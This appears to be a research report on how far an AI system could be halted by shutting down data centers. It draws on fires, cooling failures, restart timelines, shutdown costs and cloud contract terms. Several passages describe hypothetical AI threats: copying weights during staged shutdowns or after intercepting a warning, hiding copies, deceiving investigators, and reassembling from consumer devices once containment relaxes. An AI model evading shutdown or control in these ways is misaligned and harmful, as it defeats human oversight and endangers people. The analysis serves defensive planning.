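The most useful inquiry concerns a fire at the Strasbourg site of OVHcloud, a French cloud company that had four buildings in operation there. At 00:35 on March 10, 2021, a UPS and its batteries caught fire almost simultaneously in separate rooms. BEA-RI, France's industrial accident investigation agency, could not determine the cause, but its *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022) establishes when each power source stopped supplying power.

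When firefighters arrived at 00:59, someone had already ordered the grid power cut. They saw electric arcs in the power room and could not safely use large amounts of water until the current stopped. OVHcloud's staff disconnected the burning building's backup supply at 01:13 and the other buildings' at 01:28. The site's own substations were too close to the fire for the utility's crew to work there, so the utility cut the grid power remotely from a substation upstream at 01:50, 52 minutes after the order.

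The batteries were still supplying current at 02:14. BEA-RI considers the site electrically safe from about 02:30, although its chronology is consistent with current flowing until 03:28. By then the fire had engulfed the whole building and was spreading to its neighbors.

BEA-RI attributes the delay in cutting the power partly to the lack of an easily accessible main switch and of a prepared emergency procedure. The generators were set to start whenever the grid supply failed, so staff had to disable them first, and nobody knew how long the batteries would last. A trained crew with a written procedure would probably have finished much sooner, especially without flames beside the substations. But everyone at the site already knew there was an emergency and wanted the power off, whereas in an AI emergency people would first have to be persuaded that there was one.

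Firefighters have cut the power themselves in other cases. In October 2022, a fire started in a battery room on the third basement floor of SK C&C's data center in Pangyo, near Seoul, according to Daum News' *All stakeholders blamed for Kakao server shutdown*. The building served Kakao, which runs South Korea's most popular messaging app, and Naver, the country's largest search engine. The fire department cut power to the entire building, according to EPRI's *Failure Event*, an entry in a database of battery accidents.

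On March 1, 2026, objects struck an AWS data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. According to the company's status page, quoted by 404 Media, the fire department had shut off the facility's power and its generators, and AWS was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on. The firefighters had de-energized the site and were holding it off, the strongest of the five states of a halt. They could do this even though AWS wanted to restart, because the building was on fire.

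### When the cooling stops

On July 19, 2022, the United Kingdom had its hottest day on record, according to Computer Weekly, and cooling failed at two cloud companies in London. According to Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022), alerts about two cooling systems came at 06:33 Pacific time, and engineers began assessing their options at 07:02. At 08:06 they shut down 42 percent of the region's preemptible virtual machines, which customers rent cheaply because Google may reclaim them at any time. This reduced the heat and made room for work that would have to move to other buildings.

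The engineers spent three and a half hours trying to avoid a shutdown before deciding at 10:05 to power down the affected data center. By 10:07 Google was ending every virtual machine in it, about 35 percent of those in its zone (a group of one or more data centers within a region). Google's slower shutdown in the Netherlands took 55 minutes, so the time a shutdown takes varies a great deal even within one company.

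Oracle made the same choice in London that day. It said it had powered down some equipment "to prevent uncontrolled hardware failures," according to Tech Newsday's *Google And Oracle Data Cloud Shut Down As U.K. Battles Heatwave*.

Cooling can also fail when the servers still have power. In August 2023, a dip in the grid's voltage tripped cooling units at a Microsoft data center in eastern Australia, and Microsoft powered down some of its servers to protect them. It later acknowledged that the three people on the night shift were too few to restart the cooling in time. In May 2026, lightning disturbed the voltage at Microsoft's West US 2 region, and rising temperatures forced shutdowns in two zones. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) gives the outage's duration as 22 hours and 6 minutes, a figure from an outage tracker rather than Microsoft.

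How long the equipment can run without cooling depends mainly on how much power it draws. If nothing removes the heat, the time it takes to warm by Δ*T* degrees is roughly

$$t = \frac{C\,\Delta T}{P}$$

Here *P* is the power and *C* is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the equipment and its coolant by one degree. Suppose a liquid-cooled AI rack draws 120 kW, and its cooling loop holds 100 liters of water, which absorb about 420 kilojoules per degree. If the pumps keep running but the heat has nowhere to go, the water warms by 20°C in

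$$t = \frac{420 \times 20}{120} = 70\ \text{seconds}$$

The rack's metal would also absorb some of the heat, so two or three minutes may be more realistic. If the pumps also stop, the chips can overheat within seconds because they store very little heat. A 10 kW rack with the same heat capacity as the water would take 14 minutes to warm by 20°C.

These are estimates. The Netherlands case has measured times, though its equipment was probably less dense. Google Cloud reports that a 3-millisecond voltage dip led to the loss of cooling at 16:24. Six storage clusters shut themselves down because of the heat 68 minutes later, at 17:32. The hall reached 44°C, above the safe limit for its machines, 125 minutes after cooling was lost.

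An overheating chip first slows down to produce less heat and avoid damage. If it keeps getting hotter, a protective circuit cuts its power without waiting for the operating system. In the Netherlands, the storage clusters' automatic protection acted 88 minutes before Google's engineers began their own shutdown.

A cooling failure would therefore usually slow an AI model's answers before stopping them. By the formula above, a rack that throttles itself to a quarter of its normal power takes four times as long to warm up, and it may run indefinitely if a little cooling remains. The timing is too unpredictable for a controlled stop. Automatic protection also does not keep a site off, because staff can restart the servers once the cooling works.

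### What moved elsewhere

The Pangyo fire is almost a controlled experiment because two large companies lost power in the same building on the same day. Kakao took 127 hours and 33 minutes to restore its services, according to Asia Economy's *Announcement of Digital Service Disruption Investigation Results by Relevant Ministries*. Naver had its own data center in another city and restored services from an off-site backup within a few hours, according to DCD (2022), a trade publication.

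In its own review, which Lee (2022) summarizes, Kakao blamed a lack of redundancy between data centers and the absence of a central team to manage the crisis. Government investigators also found a fire manual but no simulation drills, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT*. On the day of the fire, services were expected to be able to return within two hours of the power, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao and Naver Services Disrupted*. The comparison between Kakao and Naver is imperfect because they may have kept different shares of their systems in Pangyo, but it is still good evidence that preparation mattered more than the fire.

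The effects of Google's London shutdown varied in a similar way among the company's own services. Google found no evidence that it affected customers of Spanner, a database replicated across several sites. Cloud Tasks, which runs customers' queued jobs, stopped for 6 percent of projects in the region until Google moved the load to other zones 3 hours and 19 minutes later. Cloud SQL, another database service, did worse. Customers can pay for a standby copy in a second zone, but 31 percent of the databases with this option running in the affected zone could not switch over.

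Google's engineers also widened the outage by accident during a repair, when they tried to steer internal traffic away from the overheated zone and instead steered it away from all three zones in the region. Some customers then could not read stored data even though there were copies in working buildings. An operator who deliberately shuts down one building could make the same mistake and disrupt many customers unconnected to the target.

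Such losses still cause harm despite replication. On October 20, 2026, a power problem in a single London zone affected 38 Google services, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). The problem disrupted card payments and transfers for customers of the financial app Revolut across Europe.

Operators sometimes have a backup site and decide not to use it. In November 2025, cooling failed at a CyrusOne data center near Chicago, and CME, a large futures exchange, stopped trading for about ten hours. CME had a backup site but did not switch to it because it initially expected a short interruption. Switching sites has its own risks, and an exchange that switched for every brief fault would cause more disruption than it prevented. Such hesitation can help someone who is trying to keep a system halted, but they can't rely on it.

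The losses in the Gulf are the best evidence on what happens when several sites fail. According to Fortune (2026), drones struck two AWS data centers in the UAE, and another drone damaged a third, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. The food delivery service Talabat, the ride-hailing company Careem and several financial firms had outages or degraded service and then recovered. EnterpriseAM, a business news site, reported that services were returning as they moved to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia, but that the app of one bank, ADCB, was still down. EnterpriseAM's own website came back after its staff moved it to another region and restored missing data by hand from local systems.

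AWS lost its Bahrain region in two stages, which gave customers time to leave. After the first zone was damaged in March, AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions. Most had done so by April, when disruption to a second zone made the whole region unavailable, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026).

A staged shutdown of AI sites could have the same effect. At 11 minutes per copy, as in the earlier example, an hour between closures is long enough to send a 405-gigabyte model to five new sites, one after another. The delay would matter less if every site were already isolated from the network. If isolation is impossible, the Bahrain case is a reason to close the sites together, although grid operators might want them closed one by one.

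### What did not come back

Losing a site permanently destroys only what had no copy elsewhere. The Strasbourg fire destroyed one building and 4 of the 12 rooms in another. At its height, about 3.6 million websites were unavailable, according to the French inquiry. OVHcloud told customers to activate their disaster recovery plans, and some customers had lost data, according to ITPro's *Investigation underway into cause of OVH data centre fire*. The company had to keep undamaged buildings powered off while inspectors made safety checks. DCD reports that firefighters returned on March 20, ten days after the first fire, to deal with another in a battery room on the same site.

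The fire in Daejeon on September 26, 2025 did more lasting damage to public services. It broke out in a data center of the National Information Resources Service, which runs computers for South Korea's government. The fire halted 709 systems and destroyed 96 of them. According to Asia Economy's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, only 4.3 percent of the site's systems had a backup server ready to take over, and none of the 96 did. Some services that ran from the agency's other two sites continued.

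Most of the destroyed systems had backup data. The exception was the G-Drive, where civil servants stored 858 terabytes of files. A ministry source quoted by BEST Magazine said it was too large to back up. The leading AI models are small enough to copy. The 405-gigabyte model in the earlier example is about 2,100 times smaller than the G-Drive, so a developer could easily keep its weights at every site it uses.

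Recovery in Daejeon was slow even for systems that the fire had not destroyed. Three days after the fire, the government expected to need up to a month to recover the 96 destroyed systems, according to Lee (2025), in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. Asia Economy's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident* reports that 357 of the 709 systems were working again after 21 days. Even if all 357 were systems that had survived the fire, 256 of the 613 surviving systems were still down. By October 23, 450 systems, or 63 percent, were working again, according to W.Media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025).

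Losing part of a site can keep the rest down for weeks, because many programs depend on networks, storage and other programs that have to come back first. This suggests that a shutdown could last. But the government restored its most important systems sooner, and 77.5 percent of those in the top grade were working after three weeks. A developer would presumably also restore its most valuable model first.

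After Iranian strikes on its Gulf facilities, AWS said in September 2026 that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to resources held only in one of its three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) describes the data loss in both countries as permanent. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones, with no date for their return, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The strikes disabled the hardware for more than six months, but most customers had already resumed operations in other regions, so most of the work continued.

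Suppose the hypothetical developer's twelve sites all hold the released model, but only the campus holds a newer version. A fire that destroyed the campus could eliminate the newer version, while the eleven leased sites went on serving the released one. A deliberate power cut would leave even the newer version intact on the campus's disks.

### Why a deliberate shutdown would differ

Accidents usually hit one site at a time, and cloud companies design for that. An order to halt many sites at once would remove the spare capacity that failover needs. AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its services were designed to withstand because it affected more than one zone. Single-site accidents may therefore make workloads look more resilient than they would be in a well-coordinated shutdown.

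Publicity creates a bias in the other direction. When a building fails and its work moves without trouble, users notice nothing and journalists have little to report, so the famous cases are mostly those where failover went badly. The Energy Incident Register is also far from complete. According to ServerNews, it listed 174 incidents soon after the count of 93. If the missing cases include many successful failovers, a typical site loss interrupts services less than the table suggests.

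Nobody resisted the shutdowns in Strasbourg, London or Pangyo. The owners helped, and no program tried to copy itself or deceive the staff. Attacks are a partial exception, because an enemy can choose its targets and return to them. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* covers a drone strike on a site in Vladimir owned by the Russian internet company Yandex. But such an attacker wants to destroy the building, while the people inside are trying to save the service. An authority acting against a dangerous AI system would want the buildings intact, the staff to cooperate and the system to stay off.

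The recovery times in the table are also a poor guide to how long a deliberate halt would last, because in each case people wanted to restart as soon as they safely could. Google's machines in London were mostly intact, and most virtual machines were running again about six hours after the cooling returned. A deliberate shutdown would leave machines in similar condition, so it would resemble London more than Daejeon and would last only as long as someone kept the site off.

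Few of these losses are known to have involved large AI clusters. Google's list of affected services in London includes Vertex AI Online Prediction, which runs customers' models, but most of the published detail concerns databases, storage and general-purpose machines. Those workloads depend on current data. A bank that restarts from last week's records loses a week of payments, so it may wait for the original site to return. A finished AI model can be restarted elsewhere from any complete copy, because its weights no longer change. A frontier training run would be much harder to move because it needs so many chips.

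## Restart times and the cost of a shutdown

The unplugging argument holds only if the consequences of a shutdown are mild enough that someone would order one. They include idle hardware, lost work, damaged equipment and harm to people who depend on the site. Most of these get worse the longer the site is offline, so their severity depends on how soon a restart can safely begin and how long it takes.

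The damage also depends on how the site went down. In a clean stop, programs save their work before the power goes off, so little is lost except time. An abrupt power loss erases whatever is in memory and can interrupt a write to disk, leaving copies of the same data that don't match. VergeIO, which sells software for running server clusters, warns that no distributed storage system can fully guarantee against corruption when machines lose power abruptly and simultaneously. If the site stays without power for a long time, discharged batteries deteriorate, coolant that isn't circulating can freeze in winter, and the time-limited certificates that servers use to identify one another expire.

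### Restarting in order

Staff restart a dark data center roughly from the bottom up:

1. *Power:* Electricians inspect the equipment and close the breakers one circuit at a time.
2. *Cooling:* Pumps, fans and chillers have to run before the racks carry any load.
3. *Network:* Switches start, followed by internal services such as address lookup.
4. *Storage:* Disks come online, and software checks whether the copies of each file agree.
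5. *Control plane:* The scheduler, databases and sign-in service start.
6. *Customer workloads:* The control plane starts customers' programs in batches.

The best-timed public example comes from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects website traffic. It used about 10 percent of the capacity of a colocation building in Oregon run by Flexential. Prince (2023), in *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage*, gives these times:

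| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2, 11:44–12:01 | The batteries run out and every customer loses power |
| November 2, 12:48 | Flexential restarts the generators |
| November 2, 22:48 | Flexential has replaced Cloudflare's faulty breakers and confirms clean power |
| November 3, morning | Cloudflare starts its network equipment, then thousands of servers |
| November 4, 04:25 | All services are working |

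Cloudflare needed almost 30 hours, including a night's rest for its exhausted staff, to restore its services after stable power returned. It didn't know how many times its servers had lost and regained power, so it rebuilt everything. The servers that configure all the others took three hours to rebuild, and each remaining server took between 10 minutes and two hours. Engineers rebuilt many at once, but some services could not start until others were running.

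The building lost power again in March 2024, and by then Cloudflare had rehearsed. *Major data center power failure (again)* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman, 2024) reports a cold start of roughly 10 hours, compared with 72 hours the first time. The 72-hour figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier timeline, in which the whole incident lasted about 41 hours. Even against 41 hours, the second restart was about four times as fast. Practice probably explains much of the improvement, but the electrical fault was also simpler.

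Once its servers are ready, a training run still has to connect its GPUs to one another, which Salpekar and colleagues found took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step can then take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. In a restart described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), loading the checkpoint took only 11.8 percent of the time between the failure and the first completed step.

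Some operators restart customers' programs before the tools for managing them. *Handling a Complete Failure*, part of the manual for the widely used open-source cloud system OpenStack, gives an example list of priorities in which users' virtual machines and their public network connection come back before the sign-in service, and the operators' dashboard comes back last. That order makes sense after an ordinary power failure, because customers want their machines back, but after an AI emergency it could put the dangerous system back online before anyone had the usual means of stopping it.

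### Circular dependencies and surges

A restart can get stuck if two services each need the other to be running before they can start. For example, the scheduler may have to read a database before it can start anything, but the scheduler also has to start that database. Engineers may not notice the loop for years, because in normal operation at least one of the two is always running.

Meta (2026) describes how it dealt with this problem in Twine, the system that places programs on its servers. Meta's engineers identified what Twine's own services need in order to start, and they test every software change for new loops. They also built a recovery kit that can start those services without Twine.

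Meta then tested the whole arrangement by cutting power to entire regions without warning. It began with regions not yet in use, moved on to its newest and smallest ones, and eventually powered off large regions running storage and AI work. It found what it calls a "boomerang" problem, in which the shutdown signal also stopped the software coordinating the shutdown, so some services never received the signal and kept running. Meta solved this by letting its control plane ignore shutdown signals caused by power loss. An emergency stop for an AI system could fail in the same way if it shut down its own controllers too early.

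Load has to return in steps, for electrical and software reasons. After its 2021 outage, Facebook (2021) worried that suddenly restoring tens of megawatts at a data center could endanger everything from electrical systems to caches, which hold frequently used data. When caches are empty, every request goes to the databases behind them. Retries add to the surge. When Cloudflare moved some services to a backup site in 2023, retries overwhelmed those services until engineers limited the rate of requests.

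The hypothetical 300 MW campus has 120 zones of 2.5 MW each. Staff restoring one zone a minute would need two hours to bring back the full load, assuming that nothing tripped and the utility agreed to the pace.

### What a power cut does to the hardware

Crusoe claimed that rapid shutdowns would damage hardware across its clusters, but the Texas commission never decided whether they would. The most relevant measurements are old. In *Reading between the lines of failure logs*, El-Sayed and Schroeder (2013) analyzed nine years of records from about 2,900 machines in ten computing clusters at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They compared failures after power problems with failures in a randomly chosen period.

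| Measure | Change after a power outage |
|---|---|
| Failures of power supplies, within a month | 20 times as likely |
| Failures of node boards (main circuit boards), within a month | 16 times as likely |
| Memory failures, within a month | 5 times as likely |
| Processor failures, within a month | No clear increase |
| Software failures, within a week | 45 times as likely |

Most of the software failures involved storage, which supports VergeIO's warning. About a quarter of the affected machines needed unscheduled maintenance within a month of an outage or a power spike. El-Sayed and Schroeder also found that hardware failures were about 40 times as likely the day after a fan failed, which is another reason not to halt a data center by stopping its cooling.

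These results are good evidence that abrupt power loss harms servers, but the damage to a modern AI cluster may differ. The Los Alamos machines had no AI chips, and an accidental outage may come with surges that a planned disconnection would avoid. No comparable measurements for AI chips or optical links appear to be public.

Published failure rates for AI clusters mostly come from normal operation. In a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. GPU memory caused 22.9 percent of them, and network switches and cables caused 5.3 percent. Estimates for network links vary widely. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation in which each link lasts five years on average, so a link fails in less than half an hour in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production data from Alibaba, where 0.057 percent of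 such links failed each month. At that rate, one of 100,000 links would fail about every 13 hours. Neither figure measures how many links would fail to come back after a shutdown.

Malik's August 2026 investigation, which is sometimes relevant to shutdowns, concerns damage from the rapid power swings of everyday AI work. It relies on interviews with more than three dozen power experts rather than measurements. Several described broken cranks in small gas engines, and the head of a testing company said worn parts could cause electrical arcs that might damage chips. Drew Baglino, whose company is developing equipment to manage power swings, said AI sites sometimes draw 50 percent more than their design capacity for a split second. Some interviewees sell remedies for the problem, but others are insurers or regulators.

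A campus whose load swings every five seconds goes through more than 17,000 swings a day. A shutdown adds one larger swing, so it should cause little additional wear. A restart could still expose equipment that years of swings have weakened. At the Oregon site, Prince did not know whether the electrical fault had broken Cloudflare's breakers or they had already been faulty.

Meta's drills are the closest thing to direct evidence about modern hardware. Before the drills, the company decided that it would accept some rack failures but not permanent damage to its facilities or loss of stored data. It went on to cut power to large regions, which suggests that the damage was tolerable. But Meta has not published its failure counts, and some of its racks have batteries that let servers save the contents of memory, so a data center without them might do worse.

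### The cost to the campus

At 1.5 kW per chip, the figure for the first Colossus, the 300 MW campus holds 200,000 AI chips. Rental prices differ by chip and contract, so we assume $3 per chip per hour. If all the chips would otherwise be rented, idling the campus costs

$$200{,}000 \times \$3 = \$600{,}000\ \text{per hour}$$

The shutdown would cost the owner $10,000 a minute, or $14.4 million a day. Each dollar added to each chip's hourly rental price raises the hourly cost by $200,000. Malik reports estimates of lost revenue from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute, depending on the facility and its work. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the owner would save only $18,000 an hour on electricity.

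Checkpoints limit the cost of lost training work. If the whole campus is training one model and saves a checkpoint every 33 minutes, as Meta's system does, an abrupt shutdown destroys at most about $330,000 of work. With the three-hour interval mentioned in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, the maximum is $1.8 million. A clean shutdown avoids nearly all of this loss if there is time to save a checkpoint first.

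Repairs could cost much more or much less than the idle time. The campus has 25,000 servers with eight chips each. If a quarter of the servers needed maintenance, as at Los Alamos, and each was down for four hours, the lost rental income would be another $600,000. But if the power cut destroyed 1 percent of the chips, and each cost $30,000 to replace, the bill would be $60 million. The failure rate of AI chips after a power cut is the most important unknown in this estimate.

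Owners already tolerate a lot of downtime. A person who finances data centers told Malik that some AI sites were running only about 80 percent of the time. Such a site loses as much computing in five ordinary days as it would in a full day's shutdown.

### The cost to everyone else

Users' losses are harder to estimate. *AIDA* (2026) describes a registry of 2,977 incidents at 30 providers of AI and related services between January 2025 and October 2026, or four to five a day. Of the disruptions to developers' access to leading models that had a stated cause, 27 percent came from the underlying cloud services. Businesses therefore have some experience of losing an AI service, but a short fault at one provider is much less serious than an order that halts several providers for days.

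Suppose a million people are using the hypothetical developer's model for work at any moment, and each loses $5 worth of time for every hour without it. Halting all twelve sites would cost them $5 million an hour, more than five times the $930,000 in idle chips. If only the campus shuts down, the leased sites can still answer 59 percent of requests, so users lose about $2 million an hour. A halt that stops the model everywhere will therefore cost users more than one that leaves it running at some sites.

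Customers can reduce the cost of a shutdown by preparing alternatives in advance. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same leading models and have fewer resources for alternatives. He recommends listing which important processes use which models, then planning a fallback for each.

A shutdown could endanger life by cutting off services such as emergency call dispatch, hospital records, systems for prescribing and dispensing drugs, and remote patient monitoring, and money is a poor measure of that harm. Many of these services share buildings with AI hardware, and some may come to depend on AI models. A hospital that has practiced with paper records can cope for some hours, but an ambulance dispatcher may need a backup system within minutes. An emergency planner would want to know how long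 each service can run without its usual systems before deciding which breakers to open and which services to reconnect first.

### When it is safe to restart

Turning a system off gives responders time, but it does not remove whatever made the system dangerous. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, therefore separates containment from threat neutralization. Containment stops an incident by denying the AI system what it needs to operate, such as data centers, networks and electricity, while neutralization removes the threat itself. He argues that lifting containment too early restores the conditions that existed before it.

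The steps needed to neutralize a threat depend on its cause. In an accidental loss of control, such as automated systems reacting to one another too quickly, disabling the link between them may be enough. Gruetzemacher compares the right response to a circuit breaker, which acts automatically and resets quickly. An adversarial system might hide copies of itself, deceive investigators or restart by default when the servers come back on. In that case, he recommends keeping each measure in place until someone verifies that the threat is gone.

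He leaves the methods of verification outside his framework, but his distinction implies at least these checks:

1. Investigators establish what the system did and how it escaped its restrictions.
2. The developer accounts for every running and stored copy, including those at other companies.
3. Engineers replace all credentials and rebuild the management servers from software they trust.
4. They start a small group of servers in a diagnostic "safe mode," which Gruetzemacher suggests designing specifically for AI data centers. Those servers have no outside connection and do not load the suspect model.
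5. They reconnect unrelated customers in batches and keep the suspect model off until someone separately approves its return.

Rebuilding alone could take longer than an ordinary restart. If engineers can rebuild 1,000 of the campus's 25,000 servers at a time, at an hour each, they need 25 hours, plus three for the management servers, or 28 hours in total. At Cloudflare's range of 10 minutes to two hours per server, the total would be 7 to 53 hours. The table adds the 28-hour estimate to a 10-hour restart like Cloudflare's second one, though a large AI campus could well take longer.

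| Action | Time offline | Cost of idle chips |
|---|---|---|
| Clean stop of one 2.5 MW zone | 2 hours | $10,000 |
| Clean stop of the campus | 2 hours | $1.2 million |
| Abrupt power cut, then a practiced restart | 10 hours | $6 million |
| Abrupt power cut, restart and full rebuild | 38 hours | $22.8 million |
| Campus held off during a two-week investigation | 336 hours | $202 million |

Accounting for every copy of the model could take longer than any other step. OpenAI found a leftover version of its model six days after staff had reported the whole model family shut down. Six days of idle chips would cost the campus $86 million, so its owner would press to restart before the search was complete. Restoring service to unrelated customers first would reduce that pressure, if responders could show that those customers' servers were clean.

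Checks at the campus cannot rule out a surviving copy elsewhere. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a program that monitors the news. When the program detects that authorities are relaxing their measures, it reassembles the system. This is a thought experiment about future systems, and he acknowledges that the reassembled system might run very slowly. He points out that keeping some containment in place indefinitely would be the surest protection, but considers that unlikely unless the incident had come close to an existential disaster.

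### Whether cost delays the order

People might reasonably hesitate to order an expensive shutdown on weak evidence. In simple terms, a shutdown is worthwhile when

$$pH > C$$

Here *p* is the chance that the threat is real, *H* is the harm the shutdown would prevent, and *C* is its cost. If responders think there is a 10 percent chance of a real threat, the 38-hour campus shutdown has to prevent at least $228 million in harm to justify the cost of the idle chips alone. A two-hour shutdown of one zone has to prevent only $100,000 in harm. Gruetzemacher proposes a similar rule for whole classes of measures, under which the damage from an incident should roughly equal the damage from the response.

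He concludes that leaders would be more willing to order shutdowns if society were more resilient to them. His main examples are food, medical supplies and electricity, because he is concerned with emergencies that could require shutting down networks or power across whole countries. The same reasoning applies to a data center. If hospitals have tested backups and staff have practiced the restart, the person giving the order has less to fear from a false alarm.

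There is fairly strong evidence that practice makes shutdowns less disruptive. Cloudflare's restart times fell sharply, and Facebook credited its drills for a relatively quick recovery in 2021. There is much less evidence that people act sooner when a shutdown is less disruptive. In September 2026, OpenAI's staff took more than two hours to end a single training run because they were unsure whether they should, although stopping it should have caused little disruption. Many companies have not tested even the less disruptive options. According to ITPro, a survey by the software company Kiteworks found that 79 percent of 459 security and compliance professionals worked at organizations without a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

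Partial shutdowns prevent less harm than full ones because other sites may take over the work. Restarting quickly is also risky, because a team that has practiced restoring service within hours may do so before anyone has neutralized the threat.

Cheap partial shutdowns are most valuable early, while the evidence is weak and the system has not spread. To get people to act sooner, companies would have to practice deciding to shut down as well as restarting. A useful drill would begin with an ambiguous alert, give the person on duty the authority to stop one zone, and measure how long they take to do so.

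## When a cloud or colocation provider may cut off a customer

Unless a developer owns its data centers, other companies control some of the shutdown switches. The unplugging argument assumes that these companies have the right to use them and are willing to. To halt a customer's machines, a company needs the technical ability, a contractual right, and someone on duty who has internal permission to act or can quickly reach a person who does. A guard who can press an emergency power-off button may not have permission to, and a cloud company may be certain of its contractual right when nobody on duty is allowed to exercise it.

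### What each provider can switch off

A cloud customer usually rents virtual machines, which run under software that the provider controls. The provider can stop one machine, revoke the account's credentials or block the account's traffic without affecting other customers. A provider that also runs the building can cut the power.

A colocation owner can cut the power to a tenant's racks and can often unplug the cables that connect the tenant to network carriers. It cannot sign in to the tenant's servers to end a program, because the tenant sets the passwords and often encrypts the disks.

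Bare-metal computing, in which a customer rents whole servers and installs its own software, falls between cloud and colocation. CoreWeave, a neocloud, has this kind of contract with OpenAI. Under their *Master Services Agreement*, CoreWeave supplies the machines and OpenAI is solely responsible for what it runs on them.

| Provider | Can it end one program? | Can it cut the network? | Can it turn off the servers? | What it can normally see |
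|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company renting out virtual machines | Usually, by stopping the machine | Yes | Yes | The account, its usage and its traffic levels |
| Neocloud renting out bare metal | Not without the customer's help | Yes | Yes | Which servers are in use, and their traffic levels |
| Colocation owner | No | Often | Yes, by cutting their power | How much power each rack draws |

A provider that can stop a single virtual machine can act on weaker evidence, since a mistake does little harm. A colocation owner has to halt everything in the rack to stop one suspect program, so it will reasonably want to be more certain.

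The building's owner may also have no contract with the developer, for example when a neocloud leases the space and rents its servers to the developer. Cutting the power could then put the owner in breach of its lease and the neocloud in breach of its contract with the developer.

### Standard terms

Most cloud customers accept standard terms, which give the provider broad rights to act at once. Under the customer agreement that AWS (2026) updated in June, AWS may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party." An AI agent breaking into hospitals would meet this test even if the hospitals were not AWS customers.

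Microsoft's 2019 online subscription agreement lets it suspend customers who break its acceptable use policy. The version in Microsoft's *For Online Services* forbids trying to gain unauthorized access to any device, account or network. Microsoft normally gives notice first, but need not if it reasonably believes it has to act immediately. A suspension can cover only "the minimum necessary part" of the service and last only as long as the problem does.

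Google Cloud's terms of October 2025 give a customer who violates its acceptable use policy 24 hours to correct the violation. Google can suspend a customer immediately to protect its own services or its other customers, but that exception does not mention outsiders. Another exception applies when a customer breaches any of a list of restrictions, which includes a ban on using the services in violation of the acceptable use policy. Google could therefore argue that it never has to wait the 24 hours. Google Cloud says the policy also applies to customers' AI agents.

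These terms can change at short notice. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks such documents, recorded changes to Google's terms in both June and September.

CoreWeave's standard terms are at least as broad. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) allow it to suspend a customer's reserved computing as soon as it discovers a material violation. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) also allows it to act against uses the policy does not specifically describe. The table compares these terms with the contract CoreWeave negotiated with OpenAI.

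| Agreement | Most relevant ground for suspension | Notice | Limits on the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, standard | Security risk to AWS or any third party | At the moment of suspension | AWS must reasonably determine that the risk exists |
| Microsoft, standard | Violation of the acceptable use policy | In advance, unless Microsoft reasonably believes it must act immediately | Minimum necessary part of the service, while the problem lasts |
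| Google Cloud, standard | Danger to Google or its customers, or a policy violation | None in some cases, otherwise 24 hours to correct the violation | Google lifts an immediate suspension once the cause is resolved |
| CoreWeave, standard | Material violation of its terms | None before suspension | Applies to reserved computing and bulk credits |
| CoreWeave, with OpenAI | Legal order or binding demand from a regulator | As soon as CoreWeave learns of a cause | Shortest duration needed, with best efforts to resume |

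Advance notice is fair to an ordinary customer, but it could be dangerous if an AI system is reading the customer's email. A system that intercepted a 24-hour warning would have time to send out about 130 copies of the 405-gigabyte model from the earlier example, at 11 minutes per copy. It would be safer for the provider to isolate the workload first, then phone someone it knows at the customer.

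### What a suspension does

Suspending an account can do more than a stop command. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, Google shuts down a suspended project's workloads and removes its users' access, so the customer's own repair software should have trouble restarting them. Google marks a project for deletion only after nine months of suspension, which leaves investigators time to ask for the data.

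Google already suspends some projects without warning. Google says it does this when a violation creates an emergency security issue, and it aims to answer appeals within two business days. These suspensions are probably the best evidence that a provider can cut a customer off quickly, though they mostly involve routine abuse such as stolen accounts and malware.

A suspension can also lock out the people who need to fix the problem. In *Urgent*, an April 2026 post on a Google forum, the customer vince5959 (2026) wrote that Google had suspended a hijacked project and that the application was completely down. Without access to the project, the customer could not revoke the stolen keys. This is one person's account, but a developer's responders could have the same problem if a suspension cut them off from the logs and the list of running copies. The provider would have to keep a separate means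 of access for them.

### Liability

Standard terms also limit the provider's liability for mistakes. AWS accepts no liability for lost revenue or for the unavailability of its services, and caps most other claims at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Microsoft has a similar cap and excludes business interruption. A customer suspended in error could therefore recover little, except where the law overrides these terms.

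The terms also put much of the responsibility for other people's safety on customers. Microsoft requires them to design their applications so that an interruption does not make people unreasonably unsafe. A hospital that ignored this requirement would have a weak claim against Microsoft, but a shutdown would still endanger its patients.

### Contracts worth billions

The largest customers negotiate their own terms. Google Cloud's standard terms do not apply to a customer that has signed a separate agreement, and Meta has its own master agreement with CoreWeave. The standard terms are therefore a poor guide to when a provider may cut off a frontier developer, and most of the negotiated contracts are secret or heavily redacted.

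OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave is a rare public example. By September 2025, the two companies had announced deals worth up to $22.4 billion. Under CoreWeave's agreement, the company "may not suspend Customer's access to or use of the Services" except in a few listed cases:

- A law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction expressly requires it.
- A regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand.
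- The two companies have agreed on a planned outage.
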